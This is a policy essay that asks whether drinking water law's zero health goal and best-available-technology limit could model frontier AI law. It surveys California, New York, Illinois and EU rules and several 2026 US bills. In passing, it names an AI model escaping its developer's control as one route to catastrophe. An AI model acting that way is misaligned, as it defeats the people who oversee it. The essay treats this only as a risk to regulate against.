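# A zero goal for AI catastrophe with a duty to use the best available safeguards: can drinking water law serve as a model for AI law?

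## How drinking water law pairs a health goal with a feasible limit

The Safe Drinking Water Act is the main US federal law on the quality of tap water. Most of the contaminants it covers have both a health goal and an enforceable limit. The goal is often zero, and water suppliers face no penalty for missing it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limit as close to the goal as the best available treatment allows. A legislature could regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in a similar way. It would set a legal goal of no AI-caused catastrophe and require the handful of companies that build such models to use the best available safeguards. Whether that would be a good law depends both on what AI is like and on how the water law works, which involves more than a goal and a limit.

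Congress passed the Act in 1974. A few years earlier, the Public Health Service had examined 969 water systems in five states and concluded that 41% of the people there were drinking substandard water. The first bill, in 1971, was called the Pure Drinking Water Act, but later bills replaced "pure" with "safe". In *The Past, Present and Future of the Safe Drinking Water Act*, the law professor James Salzman (2024) treats this change as a significant concession that public supplies have to manage risk but need not eliminate it. The Act therefore sets goals of zero even though its drafters did not expect to reach zero, and an AI law with the same design would also accept some risk.

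### From contaminant to limit

EPA first has to choose a contaminant. The Act's *National drinking water regulations*, in the U.S. Code, require it to publish a list of unregulated candidates every five years and then decide, for at least five of them, whether to regulate. To regulate a contaminant, EPA must find that it may harm health and that it occurs, or very probably will occur, in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to be a concern. EPA must also find that regulation offers "a meaningful opportunity for health risk reduction", which the Act leaves to the sole judgement of EPA's Administrator.

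Once EPA decides to regulate a contaminant, it has 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it. The rule normally takes effect three years later, so the ordinary timetable runs to six and a half years, although EPA may issue an interim rule sooner to address an urgent threat. In practice, choosing which contaminants to regulate has caused more delay than these deadlines. Congress wrote the current selection procedure in 1996. By January 2022, EPA had screened more than 7,500 contaminants and issued no new regulation through that procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2022). Salzman notes that EPA issued standards in 2024 for PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in firefighting foam and in making Teflon.

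For each contaminant it regulates, EPA sets the goal at a level where "no known or anticipated adverse effects on the health of persons occur", with an adequate margin of safety. According to EPA's guide *How EPA Regulates Drinking Water Contaminants*, the goal is based only on health, not on what laboratories can detect or treatment can remove, so water systems sometimes cannot reach it. The goal is zero for a chemical that may cause cancer and has no dose that EPA considers safe.

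Although nobody enforces the health goal, it has a legal function because EPA must set the enforceable limit as close to it "as is feasible". To defend a lax limit, the agency has to show that a tighter one is not feasible or (since 1996) would not be worth its cost. Showing that the remaining risk is small is not enough.

Under Congress's definition, a limit is feasible if suppliers can meet it with "the best technology, treatment techniques and other means" that the Administrator finds to be available, "taking cost into consideration". The Administrator must first examine how well those means work "under field conditions and not solely under laboratory conditions".

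Before 1986, the test was the best technology "generally available". Congress removed "generally" so that limits would reflect everything current technology could do. In EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1987), which set the limit for benzene, the agency concluded from this change that it could rely on a technology few utilities yet used, as long as someone had tested it outside the laboratory. It also concluded that it did not need field results for every contaminant, because it could use laboratory or pilot data to project how a field-tested technology would perform on another contaminant. The agency's current description, in *Reviewing Treatment Methods for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards*, sounds stricter because its criteria include consistent removal of the target contaminant in the field.

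Congress also set a minimum standard for what counts as "best" in controlling synthetic organic chemicals. The Act declares granular activated carbon feasible for this purpose, and any other method that EPA calls best must work at least as well.

Cost matters mainly in terms of whether large suppliers can afford a technology. EPA read the legislative history to mean that the test is whether large metropolitan and regional systems could reasonably afford it. According to the Congressional Research Service, systems with more than 10,000 customers account for only about 9% of community water systems but 83% of the people served. A limit that these systems can afford can be difficult for a village to meet, so much of the rest of the Act helps small suppliers through lists of cheaper equipment, extra time, and variances (permissions to depart from a standard).

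EPA must list the technologies it finds feasible for meeting a limit. Utilities must meet the limit, but EPA may not require them to use any of the listed technologies.

### Benzene: a goal of zero and a limit of five

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes cancer, and EPA set its goal at zero. The limit could not also be zero, because no laboratory can verify that water contains no benzene at all and no treatment plant can guarantee it. In the 1987 rule, EPA set the limit at 0.005 milligrams per litre.

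It named two technologies as the best available. Granular activated carbon traps the chemical on a filter bed. Packed tower aeration trickles water down a column while air blows through the water and carries the chemical off. Both removed 90 to 99% of chemicals of this type and had already worked in many parts of the country.

EPA compared the cost of a 5-microgram limit with that of a 1-microgram limit for benzene and three similar carcinogens together. At 5 micrograms, about 1,300 community water systems would have to install treatment, at a capital cost of $280 million. At 1 microgram, 3,800 systems would have to do so, at a capital cost of $1.3 billion. EPA concluded that the cost of the additional removal was "not warranted".

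That was a judgement about national cost. The technology could go lower, since EPA reported that carbon had kept chemicals of this type below detectable levels for a year or longer in a number of places. The agency also did not base the choice on a finding that large utilities could not afford the tighter limit. It thought even systems with 25 to 100 customers could afford treatment down to 5 micrograms, and it estimated that the whole rule, which covered eight chemicals, would cost each family $3 a year in a large system and $41 in a small one. The phrase "taking cost into consideration" therefore already allowed EPA to consider whether removing the last few micrograms was worth the cost, nine years before Congress explicitly gave it that power. EPA set a limit of 2 micrograms for vinyl chloride, another carcinogen in the same rule, because aeration could reach that level and the agency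 expected no extra cost.

Laboratory capability also supported a benzene limit of 5 micrograms per litre, about the lowest concentration that good laboratories could reliably quantify in routine work. A few of the most experienced could detect a tenth of that or less, but only under ideal conditions. Ordinary laboratories could not have checked compliance with a limit of 1 microgram per litre as reliably. EPA also checked that the estimated cancer risk at its chosen limits generally fell within the range it accepts for such chemicals.

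A utility whose water averages 3 micrograms of benzene per liter over a year misses the zero goal but breaks no law. If the average is 6, the utility is in violation regardless of its equipment, unless it has a variance or an exemption. EPA has said that a zero goal does not imply actual harm just above zero, and that it regards water within the limit as safe.

In July 2026, *Maximum contaminant levels for organic contaminants* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal rules, still listed the same limit and the same two technologies. The goal is still zero in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum contaminant level goals for organic contaminants*.

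### Exceptions and review

When EPA finds that measuring a contaminant is not economically or technologically feasible, it may replace the numerical limit with a required process, called a treatment technique. The lead rule, for example, relies mainly on treatment that keeps pipes from corroding, because most lead enters the water after the water leaves the plant.

Since 1996 EPA may also set a looser limit than the feasible one if it finds that the feasible limit's benefits would not justify its costs. The Congressional Research Service lists two uses of this power up to 2022. For arsenic, EPA judged 3 micrograms per litre feasible and chose 10; for uranium, it judged 20 feasible and chose 30. In both cases it expected the costs to fall mainly on small systems. Congress withheld the power for *Cryptosporidium*, as EPA's *SDWA Economic Analysis* confirms. Unlike arsenic and uranium, which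 are slow poisons, this parasite is an acute threat, and it caused a 1993 outbreak through Milwaukee's water supply.

A less familiar exception applies when treating water to the feasible level would increase other contaminants or interfere with other treatment. EPA may then choose a different level that minimises the overall risk to health.

The Act has no general ceiling on risk. If the best affordable treatment leaves a dangerous amount of a contaminant in the water, the feasible limit is that amount. The closest the Act comes to a ceiling is in its rules on variances. A state may excuse a supplier whose source water is so poor that even the best technology cannot meet the limit, but only if the variance creates no unreasonable risk to health.

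EPA must review each regulation at least every six years and revise it as appropriate, and no revision may protect health less than the rule it replaces. The duty was stronger when EPA issued the benzene rule, because the law then called for review every three years and for amendment whenever better technology allowed more protection. The present rule against backsliding does not require limits to get tighter, and Salzman observes that most of the standards have not changed since EPA adopted them in the 1970s and 1980s.

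### A specimen clause for AI

Transferring the design to AI requires defining two more terms, catastrophic risk and safeguard. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) provides a working threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a model. Examples are filters that block dangerous requests, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), monitoring of use, and restricted access. A threshold based on the amount of computation that goes into a model would make "frontier" precise enough for a statute. California's starts at 10^26 operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

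The following clause is an illustration. It comes from no law or bill.

> (a) The national goal is that no frontier AI model cause, or materially contribute to, a catastrophe. The goal guides the Agency and creates no liability. (b) Each frontier developer shall keep the catastrophic risk from its models as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available safeguards. A safeguard is available if the Agency finds that it works in deployed systems, not only in laboratory tests, and that frontier developers as a class can afford it. (c) The Agency shall publish a list of the available safeguards. A developer shall use the listed safeguards, or others that it shows to be at least as effective. (d) The Agency shall review the list at least once a year and revise it as appropriate. No revision may reduce protection.

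The specimen clause differs from drinking water law in three ways. First, its list of safeguards is compulsory unless the developer can show that an alternative is equally good. EPA's list of technologies can be optional because water systems must meet a numerical limit. No comparable number exists for catastrophic risk, so if developers were free to ignore the list, nobody could check whether they had met their duty. The compulsory list makes the clause more like a treatment technique than the benzene limit. Second, the review is yearly instead of every six years, because developers now replace their leading models within months. Third, the legislature names the hazard itself, which removes the stage of selecting what to regulate that has delayed water regulation, although the agency would still have to work out which routes to catastrophe the safeguards must cover.

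The goal is not legally binding, so its value depends on whether a target of zero that no one expects to reach gives the duty a useful direction.

The duty draws objections from opposite sides. Some people want a risk ceiling, because a developer that installs every available safeguard complies with the duty even if a substantial chance of catastrophe remains. They would add a sentence barring any model from exceeding a stated level of residual risk (the risk left once the safeguards are in place), regardless of what is feasible. Others want to weigh costs, and they object that the duty requires any safeguard developers can afford, whether or not it is worth the cost. They could add something like the 1996 power, or remove both the duty and the list and rely on disclosure and liability for harm.

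The dispute over who decides what is feasible is about the list and the words "the Agency finds" in the duty. Someone has to judge whether a safeguard works and whether developers can afford it, and the companies that would have to pay for it hold much of the evidence.

Whether growing AI capability defeats the whole approach depends on the duty and the review together. A carbon filter has to remove the same chemical, benzene, every year, while an AI safeguard has to hold against increasingly capable models and the people using them. The best available safeguard could therefore improve from one review to the next while the remaining risk rose.

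Setting a limit "as close to the goal" as feasible also depends on measurement. In 1987 a laboratory could test a water sample for benzene and similar chemicals for $150 to $200. No laboratory offers a test that measures the probability of an AI catastrophe, and people disagree about what could be measured instead. One candidate is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon.

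No known law or bill adopts the whole design by name as of December 2026, though some of its elements may well exist under other names. The closest US proposals would test whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, not whether they are the best available. One is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced on July 23, 2026, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate framework for reducing catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), proposes that the federal government define adequacy by setting minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish.

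## What AI laws and bills require as of December 2026

None of the main AI laws and bills in the United States and the European Union sets a goal of zero catastrophes. Most either require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, or require someone to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Feasibility, the central idea in drinking water law, appears mainly in the EU's rules, and most clearly in an article written for a different kind of AI system. The laws and bills also differ in which safeguards they require, who chooses them, and whether anyone can stop a model.

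### Enacted law and the EU code

In the US, the states legislated first. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, federal policy since 2025 has aimed to win an AI race with China and remove burdensome regulation, while the states have kept passing their own AI laws. Three of those laws deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

| Instrument and status | Goal or risk threshold | Duty to use safeguards | Who sets the content | Who can stop a model |
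|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No goal; each developer chooses its own thresholds | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The developer | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 (never took effect) | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Implement appropriate safeguards against that risk | The developer, subject to challenge in court | The Act barred deployment above the threshold |
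| RAISE Act as amended, effective January 2027 | No goal; each developer chooses its own thresholds | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Mainly the developer | Nobody under this law |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted | None in the duties it shares with the other two states | Transparency and incident reporting | Mainly the developer | No such power among the shared duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | Eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" | The provider, guided by European standards | National market surveillance authorities |
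| EU AI Act, Article 55 (largest general-purpose models), applicable since August 2025 | No stated level | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; adequate cybersecurity | The provider, through the Code of Practice or other adequate means | The European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary, published July 2025 | Each signatory's own acceptance criteria | State-of-the-art framework and evaluations; appropriate safeguards | The signatory, answerable to the Commission's AI Office | The signatory must hold back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable |

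SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it applies mitigations and how it protects model weights. The law uses casualty and damage figures to define the harm that the framework must address, but it sets no limit on how probable that harm may be.

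California can penalise a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A developer that falls slightly short of an ambitious framework therefore fails to comply, even if its safeguards are stronger than those of a developer that meets a modest one. Unlike the water law, California's law has no rule against backsliding, so a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

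New York's legislature originally went further with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and barred them from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban set a limit on risk, though not a numerical one. In principle, it could have kept a model off the market even if the developer had used every existing safeguard, although a court deciding what was "unreasonable" might well have considered what more the developer could have done.

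Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and rewrote the law to resemble California's. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days.

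Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. According to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, all three state frameworks include transparency obligations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, with penalties capped at between $1 million and $3 million. None of these shared duties sets a level of protection, so in all three states the quality of the safeguards depends largely on what the developer chooses to write down.

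Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the language of water law. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design, and then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must also be "judged to be acceptable".

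The Safe Drinking Water Act has a similar feasibility requirement, but it does not also require the remaining risk to be acceptable. Under Article 9, a provider that has done everything feasible is still barred from selling the system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Article 9's feasibility test is also stricter on its face, because it refers to technical feasibility and does not mention cost.

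Article 9 has two drawbacks as a precedent for frontier AI. It applies to a frontier model, however capable, only when someone builds that model into a high-risk system. Its starting date, originally August 2, 2026, has also been in doubt. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported in late April that the European Parliament and Council were broadly aligned on postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

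Article 55 is the relevant provision for frontier models. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify how far mitigation must go, and it includes neither of Article 9's tests.

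The EU's Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025; Meta refused. The Code requires each signatory to set its own limit on acceptable risk. The signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, as EPA must when it sets a health goal, and it may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

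The Code's "state of the art" standard, which looks similar to "best available technology", applies to the safety framework as a whole and to the evaluations that measure a model's risk. The safeguards themselves have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. The Code gives examples, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or releasing the model in stages, but requires none of them. A signatory therefore has a clearer duty to use the best methods for finding a danger than for reducing it.

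The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also fine a provider for noncompliance, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers in August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The duties that the three US state laws are known to share do not come with a comparable power.

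### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, but the federal government already influences which models reach the public. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July 2026. More recently, the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

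Legislation would give such decisions a basis in statute. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a fourth text. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

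| Proposal and status | Goal or risk threshold | Duty to use safeguards | Who sets the content | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | A model's benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a framework; undergo outside assessment | The developer, within minimum requirements from Commerce; licensed assessors judge adequacy | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
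| FRONTIER Act, revised version, November 2026 | No binding federal safety standard | Undergo outside verification | The developer and its verifiers | The federal government |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, December 2026 | Models must not be unacceptably dangerous | Meet government safety standards, possibly including bounds on capability growth | The federal government | The Commerce Secretary |
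| MONITOR Act, introduced December 2026 | Approval before release | Undergo outside verification and obtain approval | The regulator, relying on outside verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three named causes | Undergo outside evaluation; follow security protocols | Congress, in the text of the law; Commerce could not set standards | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

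#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the July version with three co-sponsors. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

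The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of California's approach. Large developers would publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year. Unlike California's list of topics for a framework, the bill's list has no item on applying mitigations, although a later item refers to "such mitigation". This is probably a drafting slip.

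The bill's main addition is a test of adequacy for the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether it had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

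The FRONTIER test can give the opposite result from a best-available-safeguard duty. Suppose analysts expect a model to produce $300 billion in benefits and put the chance that it causes a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer has turned down a $50 million safeguard that would halve the risk. A best-available-safeguard duty would normally require that safeguard. Now suppose the expected benefits are only $60 billion and the chance of catastrophe is still 1% after the developer has installed every available safeguard. The model fails the FRONTIER test, although the developer has met the best-available-safeguard duty. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, and an assessor could weigh benefits and risks less formally, but the two tests would still differ in the same way.

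The bill is also weaker than its definition suggests, because it does not directly penalise a developer for failing the test. A very large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it refuses an assessment, withholds access or fails to report. After a critical assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe the corrective action it has taken "or intends to take", and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Commerce could issue rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and an assessor that overlooked a serious failure could lose its licence.

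The stronger power would go to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

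Two details make this power broader than it first appears. First, an order could restrict a model based on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place, so in an emergency the Secretary could in effect require a particular safeguard before release. Second, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Read literally, this covers any such risk that exists today, even if the harm is years away, though courts might read "imminent" more narrowly.

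Trahan has since changed the bill. A November 19 press release, republished by Targeted News Service, announced an updated summary, with full text to follow. The July bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its summary. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three federal bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says talks with him continue.

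#### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills and the only bipartisan one. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

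The draft would give its most unusual powers to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

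The SAFE AI draft would let a regulator act on the source of the danger as well as on the protection against it, which matters if safeguards cannot keep up with the models. Drinking water standards limit how much benzene a utility leaves in the water, but not how much industry produces.

Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. State law would partly fill the gap, because states could demand more than the proposal does. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in a November statement on an earlier outline (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

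Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would do the verification, as under the FRONTIER Act, while the SAFE AI draft would have the government do the testing.

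Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go on sale unless the Secretary makes a case against it, whereas licensing under the MONITOR Act would keep it off the market until the developer obtained approval. Under water law, a utility supplies its customers continuously, without approval for each new batch of water, and EPA or the state acts if tests show a violation. Licensing does not determine how good the safeguards must be. A regulator could approve developers that use the best available safeguards, those whose models fall below a risk ceiling, or those whose models seem worth the risk.

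In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators on a separate Senate draft wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care in US law normally requires reasonable precautions, so a court applying it would probably consider cost as well as technical feasibility.

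#### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's threshold for stopping a model is a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same casualty and damage figures that California uses. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

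To stop the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

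Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also override the state laws, so only a new Act of Congress could tighten the rules, whereas the water law lets the agency update the limits.

Hashim criticizes the draft but thinks it handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. The company's head of federal affairs later conceded that the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

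### Which half of the water design each one contains

None of the AI laws or bills sets a zero goal, the first half of the water design. The 50-death and $1 billion figures in the US texts define what counts as a catastrophe or when the government may intervene, and are not goals. No AI regulator has to justify stopping short of zero, as EPA must for drinking water.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act has the clearest version of the feasibility duty, along with a test of acceptable risk. Its text would be the best model for a legislator who wanted both a feasibility duty and a risk ceiling, but it was written for hiring software and medical devices, and no one has tried it on frontier models as such. Article 55 and the Code of Practice contain only part of the feasibility duty, because they require evaluations to reflect the state of the art but hold the strength of safeguards to a looser standard.

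California's law and the amended New York law neither set a zero goal for AI catastrophe nor require developers to use the best available safeguards. The same is true of the duties that Illinois shares with them. These shared duties make a developer's own promises binding. New York's original Act did not require the best available safeguards either, but it did set a ceiling on risk.

The July FRONTIER Act is closer to EPA's 1996 power to relax a limit on cost-benefit grounds, but it makes weighing benefits against risks the main test and doesn't start from a limit based on what is feasible. Its emergency orders resemble EPA's separate power under the Safe Drinking Water Act to act against an imminent and substantial danger to health. The revised bill keeps a power to block models but still has no binding standard for safeguards. Anthropic's draft has a narrower emergency power, and it includes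 neither a zero goal nor a duty to use the best available safeguards.

The MONITOR Act requires a license before release, but a licensing requirement alone creates neither a zero goal nor a feasibility duty. The SAFE AI draft has the most room for a feasibility duty, because the government would set binding safety standards. Standards based on the best safeguards that work in practice and that developers can afford would be close to a feasible limit, while standards based on how much danger is tolerable would be a risk ceiling.

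## The case for a zero goal with a best-available-safeguard duty

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Supporters of a best-available-safeguard duty think a legislature can write a workable law anyway, because the duty depends much more on how well safeguards work and what they cost than on the size of the danger. Legal scholars developed this argument for pollution control, where regulators often had to act without knowing how many people a chemical would harm.

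### Setting a standard without knowing the risk

*Goals, Instruments, and Environmental Policy Choice* (2000), by the law professors Sidney Shapiro and Robert Glicksman, describes three ways to decide how much protection a law should require. A regulator can require air or water clean enough for people to be acceptably safe, require what existing or expected technology can achieve, or tighten the rules until one more step would cost more than it is worth. Shapiro and Glicksman think the first approach can make practical sense when a regulator knows a lot about how exposure causes harm and little about what the remedies cost.

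Frontier AI is closer to the opposite case. Nobody has measured how the probability of a catastrophe rises with a model's capability, but testers can measure how often a filter stops requests for help with a weapon, and developers know what the filter costs to run. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should start from the safeguards.

According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank whose scholars include Glicksman, Congress has twice switched from having EPA regulate pollutants according to their risk to requiring limits based on technology. It did so first for toxic water pollutants and then, in 1990, for hazardous air pollutants. Regulators often could not connect a discharge to a particular harm, or find the exposure at which a carcinogen first becomes dangerous.

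EU law on industrial emissions also relies on "best available techniques", meaning the most effective and advanced methods of running an activity. Morag-Levine (2024) quotes an OECD report that calls regulation based wholly on such techniques precautionary and says it leaves no room for considering scientific uncertainty about the risks. If an AI law worked this way, a dispute among experts over whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or near zero could not delay the rule.

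According to David Driesen's *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), an agency judging feasibility needs to know what compliance would cost, how many plants the rule covers and how many would close. To weigh costs against benefits, it also has to estimate the deaths and illnesses avoided and put a money value on them. Driesen argues that agencies should regulate serious hazards as strictly as they can without causing widespread plant shutdowns.

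His main example is hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen that workers breathe in. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, considered six exposure limits, from 0.25 to 20 micrograms per cubic metre of air. For five of the six, the estimated cost fell within the range of estimated benefits. For example, a limit of 1 microgram would have cost $552–570 million and brought benefits worth between $53 million and $1.38 billion. OSHA could not use these figures to choose even between limits as far apart as 0.5 and 20 micrograms. The feasibility analysis was more useful for choosing a limit. Each of the limits below 5 micrograms would have destroyed at least one industry, while a limit of 5 would have closed few plants, if any.

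Driesen took the example from an article by two of his opponents, so he did not pick it to suit his case. But feasibility does not always give such a clear answer. In a rule for pulp and paper mills, EPA chose an option it expected to close 2 of 158 mills and rejected options it expected to close 4 or 9. Driesen accepts that this took judgement, because the word "widespread" does not distinguish 2 closures from 4.

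The uncertainty is much wider for AI than for chromium. The $50 million safeguard in the FRONTIER Act example would halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, the safeguard prevents $50 billion in expected harm. If the chance is 1 in a million, it prevents $5 million. Analysts who cannot tell which figure is closer cannot say whether the safeguard is worth buying. A best-available-safeguard duty requires it in both cases if developers can afford it. The $50 million is 0.5% of the $10 billion in development spending that would bring a company under the bill's strictest rules. In the 1-in-a-million case, most of the money is wasted, which is economists' main complaint about feasibility standards.

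The duty still requires some knowledge of the risk. EPA could establish how well carbon removed benzene without knowing how many cancers benzene caused, and an AI regulator could similarly test how well a safeguard withstands attempts to defeat it. But the regulator would need to know the main routes to catastrophe, because a filter on weapons requests would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control. If two safeguards require the same engineers or computing power, choosing between them requires at least a rough idea of which danger is greater.

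### Enforcing the duty

A duty to use listed safeguards is also easier to enforce than a limit on risk. An inspector has to show that a safeguard was missing or switched off. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary would have to show that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer's experts could dispute every step of the risk estimate.

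Wendy Wagner (2000), in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, makes a similar case for pollution rules. Wagner argues that technology-based standards are easier to issue and enforce than the alternatives, treat companies within an industry evenly, and express a moral demand that companies do their best when public health is at stake. Howard Latin (1985), in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, had defended uniform standards against proposals to fine-tune them, arguing that uniform standards should be compared with what agencies can manage in practice.

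Shapiro and Glicksman draw on a 1995 comparison in which Congress's Office of Technology Assessment rated conventional regulation the most effective way to assure people that environmental goals would be met. Pollution charges scored lower because a company could pay the charge and keep polluting. This weakness matters more for catastrophes than for most pollution, because paying afterwards cannot undo the deaths.

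Most pollution rules give plants a reason to look for cheaper methods, and the specimen clause would mostly remove that incentive. Under these rules, Shapiro and Glicksman explain, the agency uses a model technology to work out what level is achievable, and each plant then meets that level however it likes. Under the clause's compulsory list, a developer would first have to prove that its own method works as well as a listed one, which could be expensive, particularly for a new type of safeguard.

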